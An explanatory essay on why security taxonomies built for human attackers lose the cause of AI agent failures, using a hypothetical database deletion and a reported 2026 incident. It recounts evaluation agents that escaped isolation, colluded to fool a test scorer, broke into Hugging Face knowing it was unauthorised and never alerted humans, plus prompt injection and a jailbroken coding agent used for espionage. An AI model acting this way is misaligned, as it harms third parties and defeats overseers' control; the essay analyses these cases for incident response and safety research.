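# What is lost when AI agent failures are classified with taxonomies built for human attackers

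## What are the different ways an AI agent can fail, and what does classifying them do?

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, then repeatedly acts through its tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on it far less often than it acts. A reader can usually check a chatbot's false statement before relying on it, whereas an agent with access to a bank account or a server may act on the same mistake in a way that is hard to reverse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) observed that organisations increasingly build agents into mission-critical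 environments when it announced joint guidance with allied agencies.

An agent failure is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm, nearly cause it, or break limits set by the operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent. Security teams often record these events using the catalogues they already use for break-ins, mainly ATT&CK and ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE publishes to describe how attackers behave. Some agent failures involve an attacker, but when no human wanted the harm, a catalogue of attacker behaviour may leave out the facts that explain it.

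### One deletion, four causes

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its files, and while doing so the agent deletes a live customer database. The log of the agent's commands shows that it searched the storage, connected to the database and deleted it. At least four explanations fit that log.

- Manipulation: a web page that the agent read contained planted instructions to delete the database, and the agent followed them.
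- Error: the agent mistook the live system for a test copy.
- Misalignment: the job ended with an automatic check on free storage space, and deletion was the quickest way to pass it. The agent knew that its instructions forbade this.
- Misuse: the agent's user wanted the damage and told the agent to do it.

Manipulation and misuse both begin with a person who intends the harm. In misuse that person is the agent's own user, whose instructions the agent exists to carry out, while in manipulation it is a third party with no right to instruct the agent. Manipulation is usually done by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. Syed and colleagues explain that this works because current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records.

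No person directs the harmful act in either error or misalignment. The two differ in whether the agent knew it would cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system did not know would follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Better information would have prevented that, and would have saved the database that the agent took for a test copy, but it would not have helped where the agent already knew that deletion was off limits. Error also includes mistakes by the people around the agent, such as an engineer who labelled the live server "test".

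Some researchers are uneasy talking about what a program knows. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, documented 50 flaws in real systems and called some of them malicious, but only as shorthand for the intent of whoever had put them there, "not wishing to endow programs with intentions". Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, so a system can be misaligned without hiding anything or resenting anyone. Their misalignment includes a learned "instinctive" bias and cases where training taught a model to believe honestly that a harmful action was good.

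This breadth matters most for recklessness. Suppose the agent that mistook the live system for a test copy had seen the word "production" in the server's name and carried on without checking. It had no wish to destroy live data, but it ignored evidence it already had. No operator wants an agent disposed to do that, so the case belongs with misalignment rather than error. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, makes a similar distinction. It classifies a failure as "alignment" when an agent submits a final output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong, and as "logic" when an agent fails to evaluate whether its reasoning is on the right track. Both agents neglected something they should have done, and the label depends on whether they already had the contrary evidence.

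A failure can have more than one cause. If a planted web page tricks a file-tidying agent into destroying a database, the agent has been manipulated, but somebody also made a set-up error by giving it the power to delete databases. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control. They also include an area for structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing just one of them would not have prevented.

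### What a taxonomy consists of

A taxonomy is a scheme for sorting things by their characteristics. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) formally define a taxonomy T as a set of n dimensions, D₁ to Dₙ. Each dimension Dᵢ has at least two characteristics, Cᵢ₁, Cᵢ₂ and so on, and every object has exactly one of them.

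The deletion of the database could be classified along two dimensions: who directed it (the user, an outsider or nobody) and what the agent believed it was deleting (the live database or a test copy). Misuse would be (user, live), manipulation (outsider, live), misalignment (nobody, live) and error (nobody, test copy), so each failure has a different pair. Without the agent's belief, misalignment and error would both be classified as (nobody). If the only dimensions were the type of command and the type of target, all four deletions would be (delete, data).

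The pair (delete, data) comes from an older scheme. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) drew on reports to the CERT Coordination Center, the first national clearing house for internet security incidents in the United States. It defines an event as an action directed at a target, with "delete" among the actions and "data" among the targets. It defines an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes on purpose, using a tool to exploit a vulnerability, to reach a result that the system's owner has not authorised. Intention separates an attack from something inadvertent. By these definitions, the company suffered the same event in every version of the story, but an honest mix-up with a test copy is not an attack. The misaligned agent is harder to classify because the scheme lists "autonomous agent" as one of the attacker's tools.

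The first choice in building a taxonomy is what to classify. One deletion may produce a dozen entries in a catalogue of actions, one in a list of events, and two in a list of causes if planted instructions met excessive permissions. Landwehr and colleagues had this problem when classifying program flaws. If a programmer hides a Trojan horse (a program that appears useful but abuses its user's rights) and it leaks secrets through an unintended channel in the system, the case contains two flaws, probably one malicious and one inadvertent, so counting cases gives a different total from counting flaws.

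Besides dimensions and categories, a scheme needs a rule for choosing between categories, and in practice schemes often fail here. Howard and Longstaff wanted categories to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable (the same case gets the same label whoever does the sorting), accepted and useful, though they expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these. Repeatability is the easiest to measure. The judge that assigned the failure labels in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was very consistent across runs, with a kappa of 0.928 (kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect), but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

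Two schemes can also classify the same kind of failure differently, even if each is applied consistently. Syed and colleagues classify an agent's deletion of active files because their names match the word "old" as an alignment failure, under misinterpreted instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies the deletion of files as a side effect of pursuing a legitimate goal under tool misuse, a category for execution faults that is separate from adversarial causes and planning failures. Two analysts using these different schemes could agree on every fact of such a deletion and still report different numbers of alignment failures.

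### Why a scheme made for one purpose fails another

Landwehr and colleagues wrote that "a taxonomy is not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens." It determines which data people record, so anyone who wants to answer particular questions from a collection of cases has to organise the taxonomy around them. They asked how and when a flaw entered a system, and where in the system it was. They recorded whether somebody had introduced the flaw deliberately because the remedies differ. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. If the serious ones are deliberate, the money may do more good in hiring trustworthy programmers and in penetration testing, where friendly experts try to break in.

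Nickerson and colleagues make the same point with computers. Someone comparing processing power will sort machines by processor, memory and operating system efficiency, while someone interested in how people use them will look at the user interface and how many applications can run at once. Neither scheme is the correct one. They add that a useful taxonomy needs enough dimensions to tell its objects apart, but few enough for people to understand and apply. These demands conflict, so a taxonomy leaves some things out by design. Bowker and Star (1999) write in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in public life, that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they thought inescapable but not inherently bad.

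The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines failure by the expectations of the person who delegated the task. Under this definition, an agent can fail by overstepping its authority even if it finishes the job, which a record of completed tasks would miss. But an agent that destroys a database because its user wanted it destroyed has not failed under this definition.

Several recent schemes divide the four causes differently because they serve different purposes. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) is about tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it. It first separates agents by whether the operator meant harm, because a malicious operator will try to evade the trace. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides incidents by whether the AI system is the object or the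 subject, because separate guidance was planned for attacks on AI and for harm from its misuse or malfunction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, 2026), published five months later, is for developers whose most advanced systems do not act as intended. Its main distinction is whether an action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so obeying a planted web page counts as instructed. The DeepMind areas group risks that call for similar countermeasures.

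| Scheme | What decides the category | Where the four deletions fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chocron and colleagues | Whether the operator meant harm | Misuse alone; manipulation, error and misalignment together |
| Raunak and Cihon | Whether the AI is the object or the subject of the incident | Manipulation alone; error, misalignment and misuse together |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Whether anyone directed the action | Error and misalignment together; manipulation and misuse both outside |
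| Shah and colleagues | Who has bad intent, and what the AI knew | Misuse, misalignment and error apart; manipulation has no area of its own |

No two rows match, and none separates all four causes. The boundaries between categories can also depend on a vendor's rules. McGregor, presenting the AI Incident Database at a NIST workshop in May 2026, distinguished accidents, security incidents and misuse, then noted that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model is not supposed to serve the request.

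The loss is hard to undo later. Someone who has only the label "unintentional harm" cannot tell whether the agent followed instructions planted on a page or misread a server name. Finding out requires the original evidence, and Chocron and colleagues point out that different parties hold different parts of it. The affected service sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the company that hosts the model has the logs of what the agent read and wrote. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and began to reconstruct it while OpenAI was separately investigating odd activity in its evaluation. Nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations came together.

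### Incidents, near misses and the families of scheme

Broadly, an incident is an event that did harm or broke a rule, and a near miss is one that could easily have done so. Official definitions are narrower and differ on whether a human has to be involved. In US law, a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates security policy. This definition doesn't require an attacker, and the loss of the customer database would meet it whatever the cause. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and The National Network of CSIRTs* (2017), which police and computer emergency teams use to exchange reports, describes a security incident as an adverse event that a human must have caused, usually maliciously. An agent deleting data to pass a check fits that description poorly.

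NIST, NSA and CISA added the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. An unauthorised payment might be only a control incident. They define a near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent had tried to delete the database, believing it was a test copy, but its account had lacked permission, the attempt would have been a near miss and the company would have kept its data. Near misses are worth recording because the agent would have made the same mistake.

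People who record AI agent failures can use three kinds of classification scheme. Incident databases collect reports and code them in fixed fields so that others can search and count them. Accident and failure-mode taxonomies list the ways a system can go wrong, whether or not anyone attacks it. Attacker taxonomies, such as ATT&CK and ATLAS, sort an adversary's behaviour into tactics (the adversary's immediate goals) and techniques (how the adversary pursues them). They suit a defender during an intrusion, who has to find the intruder's foothold and block the next step. The defender can often do both before learning whether the intruder is a person.

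## How do ATT&CK and ATLAS classify an event, and what do they assume?

ATT&CK grew out of practice intrusions. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside its own corporate network, where one team later imitated known hacking groups while another tried to detect them. Both teams assumed the intruder had already got in. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, the exercises needed a shared list of adversary behaviour. The first team wrote its scenarios from the list, and the second used it to measure how much of that behaviour it could detect. MITRE created the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

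MITRE has since extended ATT&CK to cover Linux, macOS, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

### How ATT&CK breaks down an intrusion

In ATT&CK, an intruder who wants to keep access to a computer is pursuing the tactic Persistence. One technique for this is Pre-OS Boot, planting code that runs before the operating system loads. Its sub-techniques specify where the code goes, such as the system firmware. Some techniques serve more than one tactic. An intruder can use a scheduled task to keep access or, in some cases, to gain higher permissions, so MITRE tags Scheduled Task/Job with both tactics.

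A procedure is what a particular adversary did. In an example from Strom and colleagues, the hacking group APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS, the process that holds login credentials, then copies the credentials out of memory. An analyst would record three behaviours for this procedure: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. ATT&CK also has pages for the groups that carry out intrusions and the software they use. Its campaign pages cover what MITRE calls "any grouping of intrusion activity", whether or not a known group is behind it.

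The basic unit is therefore an observed action by an adversary, and a single incident can produce dozens of entries. Most of the evidence comes from public reports about suspected advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for a long time. MITRE also accepts techniques from red teams, which simulate attacks, if real adversaries seem likely to copy them. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume a technique unless a report states it or the incident could not have happened any other way. For instance, if a report mentions web traffic between an intruder and a hacked machine, the analyst shouldn't assume it used the standard port, because adversaries sometimes pick unusual ones.

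When someone proposes a new technique, MITRE compares it with existing ones on what the behaviour accomplishes, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders can detect and prevent it. Strom and colleagues use the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a poorly secured web form. They placed it under the existing technique Exploit Public-Facing Application rather than creating a new one, because it is one way of exploiting vulnerable software and its variants don't call for fundamentally different defences. These criteria suit people who have to detect and block attacks. None of them concerns whether the actor knew the action would do harm, since this hardly varies among intrusions.

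This design helps defenders because an alert often arrives with little context, and ATT&CK connects the action behind it to a likely goal, related actions and countermeasures. But ordinary work also matches many of its entries. When an employee runs the command ipconfig to fix a network connection, the action matches ATT&CK's entry for System Network Configuration Discovery, because intruders run the same command. Strom and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They say that alerting an analyst every time would be excessive, and that the use of valid accounts rarely justifies an alert without further context. That caution matters even more for AI agents, which spend most of their time running ordinary commands from accounts that their operators gave them.

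### How ATLAS extends the method to AI systems

MITRE developed ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) with Microsoft and other contributors. It began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in 2020, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the security training company CyberDefenders. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI."

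ATLAS follows the structure of ATT&CK. In version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or crafting data to mislead it. Case studies describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques.

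Since autumn 2025 each technique has also carried a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three of them:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

These levels help a defender decide which techniques to worry about first. They also restrict what counts as evidence. If an agent destroyed a company's data with nobody directing it, no threat actor would have used a technique, so the event could not move one up to Realized.

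The same release added the first large set of techniques for attacking agents. Many came from work by Zenity, an AI security company that had compiled an open-source matrix of attacks on agents and helped MITRE adapt it. AI Agent Context Poisoning covers planting misleading content in what an agent reads or remembers, with separate sub-techniques for its long-term memory and for a single conversation thread. Discover AI Agent Configuration covers finding out which tools an agent has and what triggers it. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers making an agent send stolen data out through its own tools.

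MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The old name described an attack, but the new one also describes routine agent behavior, so it has the same problem as ipconfig. A match shows only that an agent used a tool, and the analyst has to establish separately whether an attacker was behind it.

That release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in late October 2025. In the tactic's description, MITRE warns that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that a MITRE project with industry partners, begun in 2024, had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also reported that ATLAS had moved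 to monthly releases.

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, shows how ATLAS is used. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes OpenClaw as able to make decisions, take actions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Blocking a technique that several attacks share disrupts all of them. The method finds where an attacker needs the agent's cooperation. It was not designed to find out what the agent would have done without an attacker, although Sundar says the agent's independence is what makes it unusual.

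### Four assumptions

Both catalogues assume an adversary. In ATLAS, "the adversary" is the subject of the opening sentence of all 16 tactic definitions, and 14 of them begin with "The adversary is trying to". Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK's focus more narrowly, as how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". An agent that a company installed is not external, and it didn't have to compromise anything to get into the network.

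They also assume that the adversary has an objective. Every ATT&CK technique must have at least one tactic, which Strom and colleagues define as "the reason for performing an action". The tactics cover an intruder's reasons, such as getting in, staying in, avoiding detection, stealing or disrupting, but not reasons like tidying a disk or finishing an assigned task.

ATT&CK then assumes that each recorded action serves that objective, and sometimes the code depends on the objective. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an adversary deletes files. The analyst codes this as File Deletion, under the tactic then called Defense Evasion, if the purpose was to avoid detection, and as Data Destruction, under Impact, if it was to destroy the data. ATT&CK therefore records purpose more carefully than a list of commands would. But the analyst has to choose between hostile purposes, and an agent that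 deleted files through a mix-up had neither.

In both frameworks, AI appears as either the adversary's target or the adversary's tool. ATLAS mostly covers the first, while ATT&CK's record of a September 2025 espionage campaign is an example of the second. A group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, probably linked to China, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to MITRE, human operators broke the attacks into small tasks and used crafted prompts and invented personas to get past the model's safeguards. In MITRE's technique-by-technique record, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the entry for account discovery reads "the adversary used Claude Code to query internal database user account tables". That wording fits this case, because people had chosen the targets and wanted the information.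 It has no obvious equivalent for an agent that queries those tables on its own initiative, because an analyst would have to call the agent the adversary or leave the sentence without a subject.

MITRE has been open about these limits. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK "documents known adversary behavior and is not intended to provide a checklist". They also considered applying the method in fields where no adversaries are known to operate, with building automation as a possible example. They thought the result could be useful, but its contents would be largely theoretical or come from red teams, and they would not call it an ATT&CK model. Cunningham and Dotter likewise present ATLAS as a response to the need to understand how adversaries may target, abuse, manipulate or exploit AI systems. MITRE does not claim that either catalogue explains accidents. The catalogues' assumptions are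 harmless when there is an attacker, but they become a problem when an analyst uses the catalogues before finding out whether there was one.

### Coding the deleted database

The agent that deleted a live customer database while tidying a company's files left a command log. From that log, an analyst would code the search through the storage under Discovery, the connection to the database as use of Valid Accounts, and the deletion as Data Destruction under Impact. The log would be the same whatever caused the agent's actions, so the analyst would assign the same codes.

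| Cause | ATT&CK technique for the deletion | Goal the technique implies | Actual reason for the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Data Destruction | To destroy data | An outsider wanted the data gone |
| Misuse | Data Destruction | To destroy data | The agent's user wanted the data gone |
| Misalignment | Data Destruction | To destroy data | The agent needed free space to pass a check |
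| Error | Data Destruction | To destroy data | The agent thought it was clearing out a test copy |

The implied goal is right in the first two rows, though the entry doesn't identify whose goal it was, and wrong in the other two. A strict reading of MITRE's scope would give misalignment and error no ATT&CK code, since no adversary acted, but an analyst can apply that reading only if they already know the cause. Somebody classifying the event during the incident, with a database gone and only a command log as evidence, would reasonably choose Data Destruction in all four cases. That code would still be useful, because it points to backups and access controls, which help whatever the cause.

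ATLAS does better when a planted web page caused the deletion. The analyst can record the page's hidden text as LLM Prompt Injection, the agent's use of its database tool as AI Agent Tool Invocation, and the data loss under Impact. In order, these entries accurately describe the sequence in which an outsider planted instructions, the agent followed them, and the data was lost. They also show that blocking the web page would prevent a repeat.

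ATT&CK has also begun to cover prompt injection. Its entry on invisible text characters, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, states that adversaries may use them to hide prompt injections in emails or documents. An analyst who found such characters could add that entry to the record, but the deletion would still be classified as Data Destruction.

The ATLAS entry for prompt injection separates manipulation from the other three causes only if someone finds the page containing the planted instructions. If no one finds such a page, there may have been no planted instructions, or nobody may have kept a copy of what the agent read. Under Strom and colleagues' rule against assuming unreported techniques, an analyst would leave the entry blank in both cases. Even confirming that there were no planted instructions would not distinguish misuse, misalignment and error, because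 these differ in what the user asked for and what the agent knew, while the entry covers only what an outsider contributed.

### What 832 banned accounts showed

An Anthropic study shows that something similar can happen even when every case involves an attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude for malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. They are a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to map their techniques. For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

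They made 13,873 observations, all of which fitted somewhere in the framework. The observations covered 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. The framework now has 15 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because Guru and colleagues had selected accounts that they could map, and they extracted attacker techniques from the summaries. Anything about an operation that was not a technique was unlikely to become an observation.

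They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up points for how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible consequences were. The techniques carried some information about risk. The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. But the number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

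GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, and Guru and colleagues call it the highest-risk actor they had observed. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. It differed in how its steps were joined. The operators had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools, so the agent could run a command, read the result and decide what to try next. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations autonomously. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the arrangement as "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision".

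Version 18 had entries for the individual steps, such as moving between machines and archiving stolen data, but none for an agent that links them together and chooses the next one. MITRE mentions in its prose description of the campaign that the operators used agents to automate their work, but someone counting only technique codes would miss this.

Anthropic designed the risk score and made the model's contribution one of its inputs, so an actor who hands most of the work to an agent will tend to score highly by construction. The score therefore can't prove that linking the steps together is what makes an attacker dangerous. An attack that an agent largely ran by itself had a technique profile like those of many attacks in which the AI did far less, and this narrower finding doesn't depend on the score.

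### Why complete coverage can still lose the cause

Coverage and discrimination are separate properties of a classification. Let f(x) be the set of techniques that an analyst records for an operation x, and let v(x) be a fact about it that matters, such as who chose each next step. Complete coverage requires only that every observed action in x match at least one technique. Preserving v requires something stronger:

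if f(x) = f(y), then v(x) = v(y).

The condition is that two operations with the same codes must not differ in the fact that matters. If a team of human hackers carried out the same 30 techniques as GTG-1002 by typing every command themselves, the two operations would have the same codes but different decision-makers. The condition would fail even though each step has a code. It also fails for the deleted database when v is the cause, because four different causes share one technique. In the extreme case, a scheme whose only category was "computer activity" would cover every event but couldn't distinguish one from another.

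This kind of loss is hard to notice using the taxonomy alone, because analysts can still classify every case when a whole dimension is missing. A missing category is easier to notice because some case eventually fits nowhere. Guru and colleagues found their gap because they also had a risk score, which didn't match the technique counts.

They proposed that MITRE add cross-cutting categories to ATT&CK for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour, and Anthropic began discussing this with MITRE. Their finding about missing entries applies to version 18. In version 20, MITRE added what it calls AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A category for autonomous decisions would distinguish GTG-1002 from a team typing its own commands, which might be enough in that case because human operators had supplied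 the aim. It would help less with the deleted database, because an agent chose the steps in all four versions, so all four would also fall into the new category.

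## What disappears when an agent's own failure is written up as an attack?

The agent that deleted a customer database was an invented example, but agents that OpenAI was testing did break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Security firms coded the intrusion in ATT&CK and ATLAS from the two companies' public statements. OpenAI and an independent team later studied the agents' own records, including their written reasoning, so the codes can be checked against what the agents were trying to do.

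The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got out, found leaked credentials online and uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. The agents then ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of linked servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

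### What each party knew, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account of the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous agent system had entered through the company's data-processing pipeline, taken credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company did not know who was responsible, but it wrote of "the attacker" and supposed that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It closed the entry route, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

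According to the technical report that OpenAI later published, after reading this it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

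The descriptions changed quickly after that. SecureLayer7, a security company, quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used the phrase "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That phrase would be a contradiction under Howard and Longstaff's definition, which limits "attack" to deliberate steps.

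Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, covering about 17,600 reconstructed actions. The fullest evidence on the agents' reasons is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

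This evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates the team would cover and could redact non-public information, although METR states that no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions. The three team members had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. METR warns that these agents often judged the agents they were reading about too charitably.

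### How security firms coded the intrusion

After OpenAI's announcement, Deepwatch, which monitors other companies' networks for threats, classified the event in a table of nine ATT&CK techniques and one ATLAS technique, under tactics such as Initial Access, Credential Access and Lateral Movement. Deepwatch entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" under "Intrusion Set", a label analysts use for a threat group, and listed the software that ran the ExploitGym test under "Malware/Tool".

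Elastic, a maker of security software, described the incident using six tactics and the Diamond Model, a standard way to describe an intrusion in terms of its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It named OpenAI's evaluation models as the adversary and Hugging Face as the victim. It also accurately listed OpenAI as a victim, because the agents had exploited OpenAI's systems on their way out. But OpenAI had also launched the agents, set their task and switched off some of their safeguards, and the Diamond Model has no category for an organisation that runs the adversary without wanting the attack.

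Another security firm, Secure Blink, mapped the event to ATT&CK but warned that it "does not fit classic ATT&CK campaign modeling well", because no human was issuing tasks, there was no command-and-control channel (a link for sending orders to hacked machines), and the adversary had no lasting infrastructure. OpenAI later reported that the agents had sent orders through a public dataset, so the second reason was wrong. The first still holds. Secure Blink thought ATLAS might describe the model's behaviour better, but the ATLAS tactics are also defined around an adversary.

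Deepwatch and Elastic both mentioned the benchmark in their prose, so a careful reader of either article would learn that this was a test gone wrong. That information is missing from the structured part, which is the easiest for other analysts to copy, search and count. Deepwatch would produce the same ten rows, with a different name at the top, for a human gang that broke into Hugging Face by the same route to steal trade secrets.

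### Where the goal came from

With Elastic's six tactics, an analyst can say that the agents took credentials to reach more machines, but not why they entered Hugging Face's systems in the first place. An analyst can often infer a human group's motive from its history of spying or extortion, but these agents had no such history.

OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing a hacking test, ExploitGym. Many could not pass it honestly. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an improvised message board, and started joint projects to fool the automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those projects. OpenAI supplied the original goal and the agents worked out the rest, so no single party set "the adversary's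 objective".

OpenAI presents the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's analysis agents tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. METR did not check these tags in detail. The two accounts suggest different precautions, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that wanted the scorer's code.

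### What the agents believed and what they were allowed to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

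Much of the intrusion was therefore an effort to get past a check that didn't exist. If the agents had known this, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would probably still have cheated on the test. Their false belief influenced which harm they did, but they were already willing to cheat. An ATT&CK code doesn't record either fact, though an analyst needs both to decide how much of this case was error and how much was misalignment.

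A catalogue of attackers' behaviour also leaves out permission, because attackers have none. These agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw against their assigned target, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Exploiting a program was therefore their assigned task on one machine and an intrusion on another, even though the technique was the same.

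METR found that agents often recognised that they were outside the limits but rarely stopped. One noted that the attack was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Across all the transcripts, METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This evidence counts strongly against classifying the attack as simple error, because the agents knew that nobody had authorised it.

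### What training and the test set-up contributed

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that training had also rewarded breaking out of bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

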